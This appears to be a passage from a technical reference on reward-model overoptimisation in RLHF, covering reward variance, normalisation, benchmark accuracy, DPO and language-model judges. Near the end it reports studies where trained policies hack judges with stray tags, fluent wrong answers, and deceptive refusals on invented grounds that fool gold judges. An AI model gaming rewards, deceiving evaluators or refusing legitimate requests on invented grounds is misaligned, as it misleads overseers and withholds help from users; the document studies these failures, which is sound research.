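| Pythia 1B SFT | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3.2 1B SFT | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia 2.8B SFT | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 3B SFT | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

A different reward model came first for each of the three smallest policies. RM-Tulu was clearly ahead for the fine-tuned Llama 1B but well behind GRM-Llama for the instruction-tuned version. But GRM-Llama came first for all three larger policies, so the evidence that the best reward model depends on the policy is weaker at that size.

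High reward variance does not ensure the largest gain in gold score. RM-Gemma had the highest reward variance for all six policies and produced the largest increase in proxy reward every time, but its on-policy accuracy was the lowest, between 64% and 68%. With the fine-tuned Llama 1B, it raised the proxy reward by 0.898 and the gold score by only 0.274, while RM-Tulu raised them by 0.743 and 0.320.

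How well a reward model suits a policy may depend on more than reward variance. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that results after reinforcement learning depend on whether the two models come from the same lineage.

### Does normalising rewards solve the problem?

Multiplying every score by a constant $c$ widens the margins between responses and multiplies reward variance by $c^2$, but this did not change the pattern of results in preliminary experiments by Razin, Wang and colleagues. They warn that when the true gradient is tiny, noise from sampling only a few responses can dominate the gradient estimate, and rescaling amplifies that noise too. A single constant also cannot even out a proxy's margins when they are wide on some prompts and narrow on others.

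Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. For a group containing one poor, one fair and one good response, the wide and narrow proxies both give advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. This division would almost completely undo the shrinking of the gold scores, because multiplying a prompt's scores by 0.001 also multiplies their standard deviation by 0.001. Razin, Wang and colleagues used GRPO only to repeat the comparison between policies, so their demonstration of slow learning from a perfectly accurate reward model applies to methods without this step, such as Dr.GRPO, which Ono and colleagues used.

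Whether dividing by the standard deviation helps depends on whether small score differences reflect real differences in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, it makes up 1% of the variance in scores on a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of 3, and 90% on a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of 0.1. The division gives both prompts the same weight. In the paper's experiments with a Bradley-Terry reward model, leaving it out raised win rates on two benchmarks and made responses more diverse.

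Two other papers support this. *RAGEN-2* proves that, other things being equal, the minimum error in a prompt's normalised gradient is inversely proportional to its reward variance. *Part I* (2025) found that training was more stable without the division when rewards were highly concentrated, for example on easy problems.

The case for normalisation is stronger when a program can check the answers, because low reward variance then usually means that the policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. For such rewards, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the objective for a prompt curves less when the prompt's reward variance is low, so training can safely take larger steps on that prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards enlarges the steps automatically. In the paper's mathematics experiments, normalisation improved results for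 models with 1.5 billion parameters but made no statistically clear difference at 7 billion.

Another option is to train more on prompts that already have high reward variance. *MMR1* (2025) bases its sampling method on a theorem that complements the speed limit. Under the theorem's assumptions, the expected improvement from a training step is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. This improvement is in the proxy reward, so the theorem does not rule out hacking.

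In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) change the scores themselves. Their algorithm maximizes the variance within each group of responses without changing the mean or reversing the order of any two responses. This moves nearly all scores to the top or bottom of the allowed range. If four equally likely responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the new scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which raises the variance from 0.05 to 0.25. They report considerably faster training than with ordinary GRPO.

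However, the adjustment discards information, because the best two responses now have the same score. It also turns scores of 0.490, 0.499, 0.501 and 0.510 into 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the proxy ranks the middle two in the wrong order, an error of 0.002 becomes an error of 1, and training reinforces the worse of those two as strongly as the best response.

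## Accuracy on fixed pairs: benchmarks and direct preference optimisation

Most developers measure a reward model's accuracy only once, on a public benchmark of response pairs with known winners. They cannot use this accuracy to detect reward hacking in an ordinary run, because it stays the same while the policy trains. It could still help them choose a proxy before training, if more accurate proxies reliably produce better policies.

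### Ten reward models that take turns as gold

Wen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this with ten 8-billion-parameter reward models. They trained all ten on the same roughly 105,000 comparisons, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold model for the other nine, giving 90 proxy-gold pairs. They optimised Llama 3 8B Instruct against each model using best-of-n (1,280 samples) and PPO without a KL penalty.

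They measured accuracy on the response pairs in *RewardBench* (2024), an early and widely used benchmark for reward models. To measure the outcome, they divided the policy's gain in gold score by the gain from optimising against the gold model itself:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,g - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\,g}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\,g - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\,g}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy optimised against the proxy, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised against the gold model with the same settings. The policy's regret is 1 minus the ratio, and a negative ratio means optimisation made the policy worse.

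The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate proxies therefore tended to give better policies, but proxies with similar accuracy could still give very different ones. The most accurate proxy often did not produce the best policy. One divided by its policy's rank averaged 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. This average would be 1 if its policy always ranked first, and about 0.31 if one of the nine proxies were picked at random.

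Flipping labels also creates large differences in quality, which makes prediction easier. In another best-of-n experiment, accuracy predicted results much less well for proxies trained on different parts of the data than for proxies of different sizes, possibly because the proxies in the first group had similar accuracies.

### The choice of test pairs

If the problem with a fixed test set is that its responses come from other models, sampling them from the starting policy should help. Wen's team tried this, and also sampled responses from three other models. These are the rank correlations between accuracy and the outcome:

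| Source of test responses | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's own pairs | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B, the starting policy | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The starting policy's responses gave the highest correlation for PPO and the lowest for best-of-n. The figures for the four single models vary by about 0.04 when the responses are resampled, so the advantage for PPO is small. These responses also stop being on-policy as PPO training changes the policy.

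The quality of the test responses mattered more than their source. For PPO, accuracy was most predictive on pairs of a high-ranking and a middling response. For best-of-n, it was more predictive on pairs of a middling and a low-ranking response. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises harder and so reaches better responses, which makes errors near the top more harmful. This explanation is not fully convincing, because best-of-n with 1,280 draws also depends heavily on how the proxy ranks the best responses.

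The choice of prompts also affects how well accuracy predicts results. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other four categories. With PPO, mathematics accuracy hardly predicted mathematics results (0.15), perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes the responses to others.

Wen's team also reran PPO with different KL penalties. The correlation was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 with a coefficient of 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.1. A moderate penalty may make the outcome more predictable by keeping the policy closer to the initial one. But the main experiment, which used the same reward models and no penalty, gave 0.61, so differences of this size could be noise.

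### Why accuracy does not determine overoptimisation

In one idealised case, accuracy would be enough to predict the result. If gold scores and proxy errors are independent and normal, with standard deviations $s$ and $e$, a share $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of any rise in the proxy score carries over to the gold score. Wen and colleagues relate this share to accuracy numerically, but the arctangent formula given earlier for the threshold sweep turns it into a simple expression:

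$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2} = \sin^2\!\Big(\pi\big(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big)$$

An accuracy of 65% means that 21% of the rise carries over, while 75% accuracy gives 50% and 85% gives 79%.

In the best-of-n experiments, the gold score sometimes fell. With one of the ten models as gold, it hardly fell under any proxy. With another, it fell noticeably under almost all of them, although the two sets of proxies had similar accuracies. A developer who knew only the accuracies could not have told which set would lead to hacking.

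There are other reasons for a weak link between accuracy and results. Small reward variance can slow training even with an accurate proxy, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* showed. A fixed test set may also count errors that have no effect on the policy. Shang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified policy, a softmax over fixed features. Suppose the proxy and gold rewards differ by at most $\Delta$, and only on a set of responses $\mathcal{Z}$. Policies trained on the two rewards then stay within a total variation distance $\epsilon$ of each other until time $T$ if

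$$\pi_0(\mathcal{Z}) \;\le\; \frac{2\,\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}$$

where $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector. Errors on responses that the starting policy almost never gives are therefore harmless for a while. But the guarantee weakens quickly. With $B = \Delta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it lasts until $T = 0.99$ if those responses have a total probability of one in a million, and only until $T = 1.68$ if it is one in a billion. With longer training, a rare response can come to dominate, as response E did in the five-response example.

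### Policies judged by people

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human voters in place of a gold model. They calculated 12 metrics for each reward model and checked which ones predicted how people would rate the trained policies.

Seven of the metrics use 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. They are:

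- accuracy on the individual votes
- two rank correlations between the reward model's ordering of 20 language models and the voters' ordering
- a correlation between the two sets of win rates
- three measures of whether the reward model is confident when it should be

The other five metrics use 2,555 problems with checkable answers and 32 responses to each. One is accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, and another is the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores separate correct responses from incorrect ones. The last three describe best-of-n with up to 32 draws: the highest share of correct selections, the share at 32 draws, and the error relative to perfect selection.

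Nine reward models then each scored 16 responses per prompt for 8,000 prompts. Frick and colleagues paired the top-scoring response with a lower-ranked one and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on these pairs with DPO. They put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes. The ratings have a margin of error of about 10 points.

| Reward model | Accuracy on correct–incorrect pairs | Policy's rating |
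|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 1189 |
| *Untrained starting policy* | – | 1178 |
| Skywork 8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 61% | 1172 |

Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the model they started from, and the largest reward model produced the lowest-rated policy. InternLM2 20B was more accurate than the 7B version but produced a worse policy. The highest-rated policy was 44 points above the lowest, which corresponds to winning only about 56% of direct comparisons between them.

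Accuracy on the individual votes was the best single predictor of the ratings. The two rank correlations had almost no predictive value. A reward model can order 20 language models correctly while misranking many individual pairs, because the errors average out. Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the rating better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 for accuracy. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category.

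Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. Frick's team had chosen popular reward models that already did well on RewardBench, and within such a narrow range small differences in score may be a poor guide to quality. The correlation therefore does not mean that a higher RewardBench score is harmful.

The accuracies in the table have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the ratings, and with nine reward models a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. Frick and colleagues also compared more than 70 combinations of metric and category, so some of the highest correlations may be due to chance. DPO used each reward model only to label a fixed set of responses, so the policy could not search for responses that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that the best-of-n metrics might do better for methods that allow this search.

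### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning give different rankings

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues compared benchmark scores with results from best-of-n and PPO. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, the reward model must score the correct response higher than three incorrect ones, so random guessing would score about 25%. They evaluated 113 reward models by using each to pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks. Benchmark scores correlated with average task results at 0.87.

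The PPO results were very different. The team used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model, against 17 of the reward models. The PPO column shows average scores on nine sets of tasks, on which the starting policy averaged 54.1. The best-of-16 column uses a different selection of tasks, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
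|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately weak | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models from a different lineage had the highest benchmark scores and did best at picking responses, but PPO barely improved the policy with them. Among the nine matched reward models, the one that scored 49.8 on the benchmark gave a slightly better policy than the one that scored 68.7. Excluding the three weak models, benchmark scores correlate at about +0.66 with best-of-16 results and −0.72 with PPO results. The PPO correlation is negative mainly because of the mismatched reward models.

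The benchmark could therefore identify a very poor proxy, but it could not rank the decent ones for PPO. The PPO results may understate the differences between the decent proxies, because Malik and colleagues report each run's best intermediate checkpoint. If one proxy led to severe hacking later in training and another did not, their best checkpoints could still look alike. They also did not report on-policy accuracy, so we don't know whether the mismatched reward models misranked the policy's responses or failed for another reason.

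Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can misrank proxy reward models. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, the trained proxy with the highest fixed-set accuracy had the lowest on-policy accuracy.

### The accuracy paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (October 2024) seems to show that high reward-model accuracy can be harmful. Its experiments trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones.

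The evidence for this is weak. The proxies' accuracies ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. The models that judged the policies had accuracies of about 70%, 78% and 71%, only about one percentage point above the best proxies. A proxy could look worse than another because it disagreed with a judge that was wrong about as often. The proxies also differed in training time, so accuracy was not the only variable.

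### How a policy defines its own reward

DPO has no separate proxy, because the policy itself defines a reward. Rearranging the exact solution of the penalised objective from the start of this reference gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. The first term is the implicit reward. It is positive if the policy has become more likely to give the response than it was at the start, and negative if it has become less likely. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy directly:

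$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Implicit-reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. Unlike a fixed proxy's accuracy, it can change during training even when the test pairs stay the same. It might therefore be a way to monitor the policy with little compute.

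However, the implicit reward measures only how much a response's probability has changed relative to the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy gives the winner 1% of the time and the loser 10%, and the trained policy gives them 0.5% and 2% of the time. The winner's probability has halved and the loser's has fallen to a fifth, so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. But the trained policy still gives the loser four times as often as the winner, and it now gives some other response 97.5% of the time.

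### Win rate and implicit-reward accuracy

In June 2024, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimisation also occurs without a separate proxy reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same difference in implicit rewards. They tried seven values of $\beta$ and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

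As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, the largest policies often reached their best win rate after training on a quarter of the data, and then got worse. IPO was less prone to this decline, and the 1-billion-parameter models were the most prone.

Gao and colleagues fitted the curve $d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$ to reinforcement learning, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The same curve also fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data don't favour either curve over the other.

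Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between implicit-reward accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates. Among IPO models of the same size, there was no clear relation. Training loss did not predict win rate any better.

One reason is that the loss depends only on the responses in the data. Suppose the starting policy gives a winner 40% of the time, a loser 40% and a third response, which appears in no comparison, 20%. Two trained policies both make the winner three times as likely as the loser:

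| Policy | Winner | Loser | Third response | DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ | Implicit-reward accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.64 | 100% | 0.10 |
| Q | 3% | 1% | 96% | 0.64 | 100% | 1.39 |

If the third response is nonsense, Q is a terrible policy, but it has the same loss and accuracy as P. An explicit KL penalty would be about 13 times as large for Q as for P. DPO's loss uses the starting policy's probabilities only for the responses in each pair, so it does not penalise the shift towards the third response.

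Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, infinitely many policies minimise the loss while giving probability to responses outside the data. They also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences. With all three methods, both sequences became less likely during training, while some sequences that were not in the training data gained substantial probability.

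### Good classifiers that write worse responses

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter measure, ranking accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the policy is at least as likely to give the winner as the loser. Four popular chat models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, ranked 40% to 42% of the pairs in one dataset correctly. Adjusting for response length raised this to 53% or 54%.

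Chen's team explains why DPO corrects so few misranked pairs. If the starting policy makes the loser $e^c$ times as likely as the winner, the trained policy ranks the pair correctly only once the pair's DPO loss falls from its initial 0.69 to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must fall to 0.58 if the loser was 10 times as likely. But the probability of a text is a product over all its tokens, so $c$ can easily reach 50 for long responses, and the loss must then fall below 0.007. When Chen's team trained Pythia 2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time the validation loss was lowest.

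They also tracked ranking accuracy and win rate during training. Both rose while the policy was close to its starting point. Later, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and the loss on held-out pairs kept improving, so a developer watching only the fixed pairs would have missed the decline. This result comes from one dataset, and each win rate was computed from 500 responses, but it agrees with what Rafailov's team found on another task.

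*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows an even sharper contrast. The experiments used an 11-billion-parameter gold model and four datasets. Offline policies learned from a fixed set of gold-labelled pairs. Online policies used the same loss but learned from proxy-labelled pairs of their own latest responses.

The offline policies classified the fixed pairs with 60% to 70% accuracy, while the online policies stayed slightly below 50%. Yet the online policies had higher gold win rates at the same KL divergence and a higher peak win rate on all four datasets. Among the offline policies, accuracy and win rate were almost unrelated.

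Better data did not explain the gap between online and offline training. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on them. On three of the four datasets, this policy was still clearly worse than the online one. Training on pairs from a finished online policy did not help much either, even though those responses were much better than the original ones. The benefit of online training seems to depend on comparing responses that the policy is likely to give at that point in training.

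### Choosing a proxy and monitoring it

Fixed-set accuracy is most useful for rejecting bad proxies and choosing a proxy for best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, the test prompts should resemble the training prompts, and a low score in one category deserves more attention than a small difference in the average. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a leaderboard's top reward model to a model from the same lineage as their own policy, rather than simply downloading the top model.

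More responses per prompt can make the test slightly more informative. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, going from two responses to five raised the correlation between accuracy and the outcome from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Calibration error, which compares a reward model's confidence with its accuracy, correlated only weakly with the outcome (0.17 and 0.06).

Once training has begun, accuracy still needs to be measured on fresh pairs. Tang and colleagues also tested their fixed proxies on the pairs that an online policy produced at each stage of its training. The proxies were generally more accurate than policies used as classifiers, but they became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data.

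## Checking the gold model: second judges and answers with a known truth

Gold win rate and on-policy accuracy both depend on the gold model's scores, so an error in the gold model affects both. In a simulation, the gold model is right by definition. That is enough to study how a policy exploits differences between the proxy and gold models, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the trained policy's responses.

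### Three uses of the same gold model

Researchers use the gold model to label the proxy's training data, to score the final policy and often to choose the training settings. Ono and colleagues did all three. They tried six KL coefficients for Dr.GRPO, six thresholds for sign certification, four settings for AdvPO and three for behaviour-supported optimisation, then chose each method's settings by gold win rate on the evaluation prompts.

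Picking the best of several noisy results makes it look better than it is. With a standard error of about 2.2 points for a win rate near 50%, the best of six equally good settings would look about 2.8 points too good on average, if their errors were independent. That is small compared with the 39-point gap between certification and Dr.GRPO on Pythia 1B, and more prompts would reduce it. But if the gold model had a systematic bias, tuning would favour settings that produce whatever it overrates, and more prompts would not fix that.

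Some experiments rely less on the gold model for tuning. In their 2025 work on off-policy correction, Ackermann and colleagues kept the default KL penalty for Pythia 1B, even though a test had shown that a weaker penalty gave standard PPO a higher gold score.

### Why both numbers can miss a shared bias

Let $q$ be the true quality of a response and $b = g - q$ the gold model's error. Applying the covariance identity to $q$ gives

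$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\,q = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(r,g) - \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(r,b)$$

The gold score shows only the first term on the right. If the gold model's errors are unrelated to the proxy score, the second term is zero and true quality rises as fast as the gold score. But the proxy is trained on the gold model's labels, so it is likely to learn the gold model's biases too.

For example, suppose the gold model overrates padded responses and the proxy has copied it perfectly. The reference response has a true quality of 2.5 and a gold score of 3.5.

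| Response | True quality | Gold score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and accurate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Padded, with one error | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Heavily padded, with several errors | 1 | 5 | 5 |

A policy that gives the three responses equally often has a gold win rate of 67% and an on-policy accuracy of 100%. As training moves the policy towards the heavily padded response, the gold win rate approaches 100%, and accuracy stays at 100% as long as the responses vary. Measured by true quality, the win rate falls from 33% to zero, and the proxy ranks every pair in the wrong order.

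Biases of this kind are common. *PromptOps* (2026) lists several that earlier studies found in language models used as judges, including preferences for longer or more fluent responses, for responses in a certain position, and for responses from the judge's own model family. Using a more capable judge does not by itself remove these biases.

### Scoring the same policies with other judges

To check whether their results depended on Skywork-Reward, Ono and colleagues had two other models judge the same Pythia 1B policies. One was GPT-4.1 Nano. The other was Gemma-3-27B, a Google model from a different family than the policies, the proxies and both gold models in their experiments. These are the win rates against the human-written summaries:

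| Method | Skywork-Reward | GPT-4.1 Nano | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-weighted optimisation | 6.1% ± 3.6 | – | 3.5% ± 2.0 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% ± 5.4 | 28.6% | 13.3% ± 3.5 |
| Behaviour-supported optimisation | 40.4% ± 1.2 | – | 21.9% ± 1.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0% ± 2.6 | – | 25.1% ± 3.8 |
| Sign certification | 60.0% ± 2.0 | 78.5% | 43.7% ± 1.2 |

The five methods rank in the same order under Skywork and Gemma. If the two orders were unrelated, the chance of a match would be 1 in 120. On the logit scale, which allows for the lower win rates under Gemma, certification leads Dr.GRPO by 1.62 under Gemma and 1.73 under Skywork. Together, these results are good evidence that certification's lead is not peculiar to Skywork. The order of AdvPO and behaviour-supported optimisation is less certain, because they differ by 3.2 points under Gemma, which is less than AdvPO's standard deviation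 across seeds.

The win rates depend heavily on the judge. The certified policy beats the human-written summaries on most prompts according to Skywork and GPT-4.1 Nano, but loses on most according to Gemma. Skywork's and Gemma's win rates differ by 16 percentage points, so their verdicts must differ on at least 16% of the certified policy's summaries. The 60.0% win rate therefore doesn't establish that this policy writes better summaries than people do.

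Judges can rank the methods in the same order and still share a bias. If they all overrate a certain style, a method that encourages that style will do well with each of them. Ono and colleagues also chose the training settings with Skywork, and the order might have been different if they had tuned every method with Gemma.

Ono and colleagues used Gemma to check only win rates, not on-policy accuracy, so the finding that certification keeps the proxy more accurate still depends on Skywork alone. They also don't report the starting policy's win rate under Gemma, so we don't know how much each method improved that policy as judged by Gemma.

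### Repeating the experiment with another gold model

To test their off-policy correction, Ackermann and colleagues relabelled the preference data with GPT-4.1 Nano, trained new proxies and policies, and had GPT-4.1 Nano judge the results. The correction still raised the win rate, from 57.0% to 70.4%.

This shows that the gain does not require Skywork as the target. However, GPT-4.1 Nano replaced Skywork as both labeller and judge, so a proxy could learn GPT-4.1 Nano's biases and the evaluation would reward them. Having each model judge the policies trained on the other's labels would show how much of each gain remains with a judge that did not label the data.

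They did correct for one bias, GPT-4.1 Nano's slight preference for whichever summary came first in the prompt. They presented each pair in both orders and counted a tie when the preferred summary changed. A reward model like Skywork scores each response separately, so order cannot affect its scores.

### Mathematics with a language-model judge

In mathematics, researchers can compare a policy's answers with the correct ones, so they don't need a gold model to know whether the policy is improving. In February 2026, Ackermann and colleagues did this when they tested gradient regularisation on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained Qwen 2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, using the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. They gave the judge the problem, the correct solution, and the policy's reasoning and answer. The judge generated a one-sentence judgement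 and a correctness score from 1 to 5. The reward consisted of this score and some points for formatting.

Without regularisation, the smaller policy's judge score rose sharply, while its accuracy on the test problems peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to exploit the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge was given the correct solution, so the policy was not exploiting gaps in the judge's mathematical knowledge.

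The table gives final test accuracies. In the columns marked "Rule", a simple program instead of the judge checked the answers during training. The results for the smaller policy are averages over three seeds.

| Training | 0.5B, judge | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, judge | 1.5B, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 20.7% ± 3.8 | 52.1% ± 0.3 | 1.9% | 72.9% |
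| KL penalty | 24.2% ± 1.7 | 44.2% ± 1.2 | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% ± 2.8 | 56.2% ± 1.0 | 67.8% | 75.7% |

The rule-based runs are a control. Unregularised training worked well when a program checked the answers, so the collapse to 1.9% must come from the judge, not from unstable training. Gradient regularisation prevented the collapse, but both policies still did worse with the judge than with the rule, by 15 points for the smaller policy and 8 for the larger.

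The comparison between gradient regularisation and the KL penalty is less conclusive because Ackermann and colleagues reused the strength settings for both from their earlier experiments without tuning them for mathematics, and used a higher learning rate with gradient regularisation.

The accuracies also depend on whether a program can find the final answer in the response. If a policy fills its responses with stray tags, the program may fail to read some correct answers, which could account for part of the fall to 1.9%. The formatting rewards may also have affected the results, since they add up to 3 points while a correct answer earns at most 2. With the rule-based reward, the unregularised 0.5-billion-parameter policy focused too much on formatting, which reduced its accuracy.

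A better judge also helps. The smaller policy reached about the same accuracy when trained with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge and gradient regularisation as it did with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no regularisation. The two runs took 84 and 88 minutes.

### Stronger judges and fluent wrong answers

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran a larger set of GSM8K experiments with judges that did not see the correct answers. These results are for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy after 150 training steps. Acceptance is the share of its answers to the test problems that the judge accepted.

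| Source of reward | True accuracy, start → end | Acceptance, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% → 44% | 65% → 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Correct answers | 61% → 65% | – |

Acceptance rose under every judge, but accuracy did not improve. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy on a larger test of 500 problems rose by 5.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 9.6. The judges therefore seem to have kept this policy from improving. For a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, rewarding correct answers produced no clear gain either, so the judges may not explain its lack of progress.

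The strongest judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, limited the damage but did not prevent hacking. At the start of training, it scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one 87% of the time, and it accepted 22% of wrong answers. Late in training, it accepted 54% of them. Its high accuracy on the starting policy's answers did not guarantee a reliable reward later.

The hacks were also harder to spot than stray tags. In one example, the policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge scored the answer 0.82 out of 1. A second judge might easily notice a response full of brackets, but it could make the same mistake as the first judge on a fluent solution with one wrong sum.

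Wang also found that true accuracy can rise because the policy gives its usual answer more consistently, even if its mathematics hasn't improved. During training, the policy samples its answers with some randomness, and the accuracy of these samples rose under nearly every judge. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's accuracy on the test problems rose by 23 points over the first 50 steps when it sampled this way, but by only 3.5 points when it always chose the most likely next token, so most of the gain came from consistency. A gold win rate measured on random samples could rise in the same way, so researchers should also report it with little or no randomness.

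### Separate models for training and testing

Most tasks have no answer key, so researchers often reserve another model for evaluation. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their human preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimised a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the one used for testing.

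This split can reveal errors that one reward model made by chance, but not errors that both learned from the same annotators or the same kinds of response.

A stronger test model does not always solve this problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold model. They trained smaller Qwen judges on its scores, then trained policies against those judges. Judges that scored immediately led to ordinary reward hacking, in which the gold score fell, while judges that reasoned before scoring produced policies with very high gold scores.

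However, these policies had learned to deceive the gold model, even though Liu and colleagues had included a rule against adversarial responses in its instructions. The policies refused requests on invented grounds and then defended the refusal. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, where an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy beat the much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash on about 90% of creative-writing prompts.

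In this case, the gold score was high and a second judge agreed, but both judges were OpenAI models and may share weaknesses. On-policy accuracy probably would not have exposed the problem either, because the training judge and the gold model rewarded the same trick. A person reading a few responses could have seen that they did not do what the user asked.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, also used a stronger model for much of their evaluation. They improved a model's written instructions instead of training its weights. They used GPT-5-mini to judge responses for the reward and GPT-5 for most other measurements. But they used GPT-5-mini for the parts of the true reward that had to be comparable with the training reward, so the training and evaluation judges were not fully separate.

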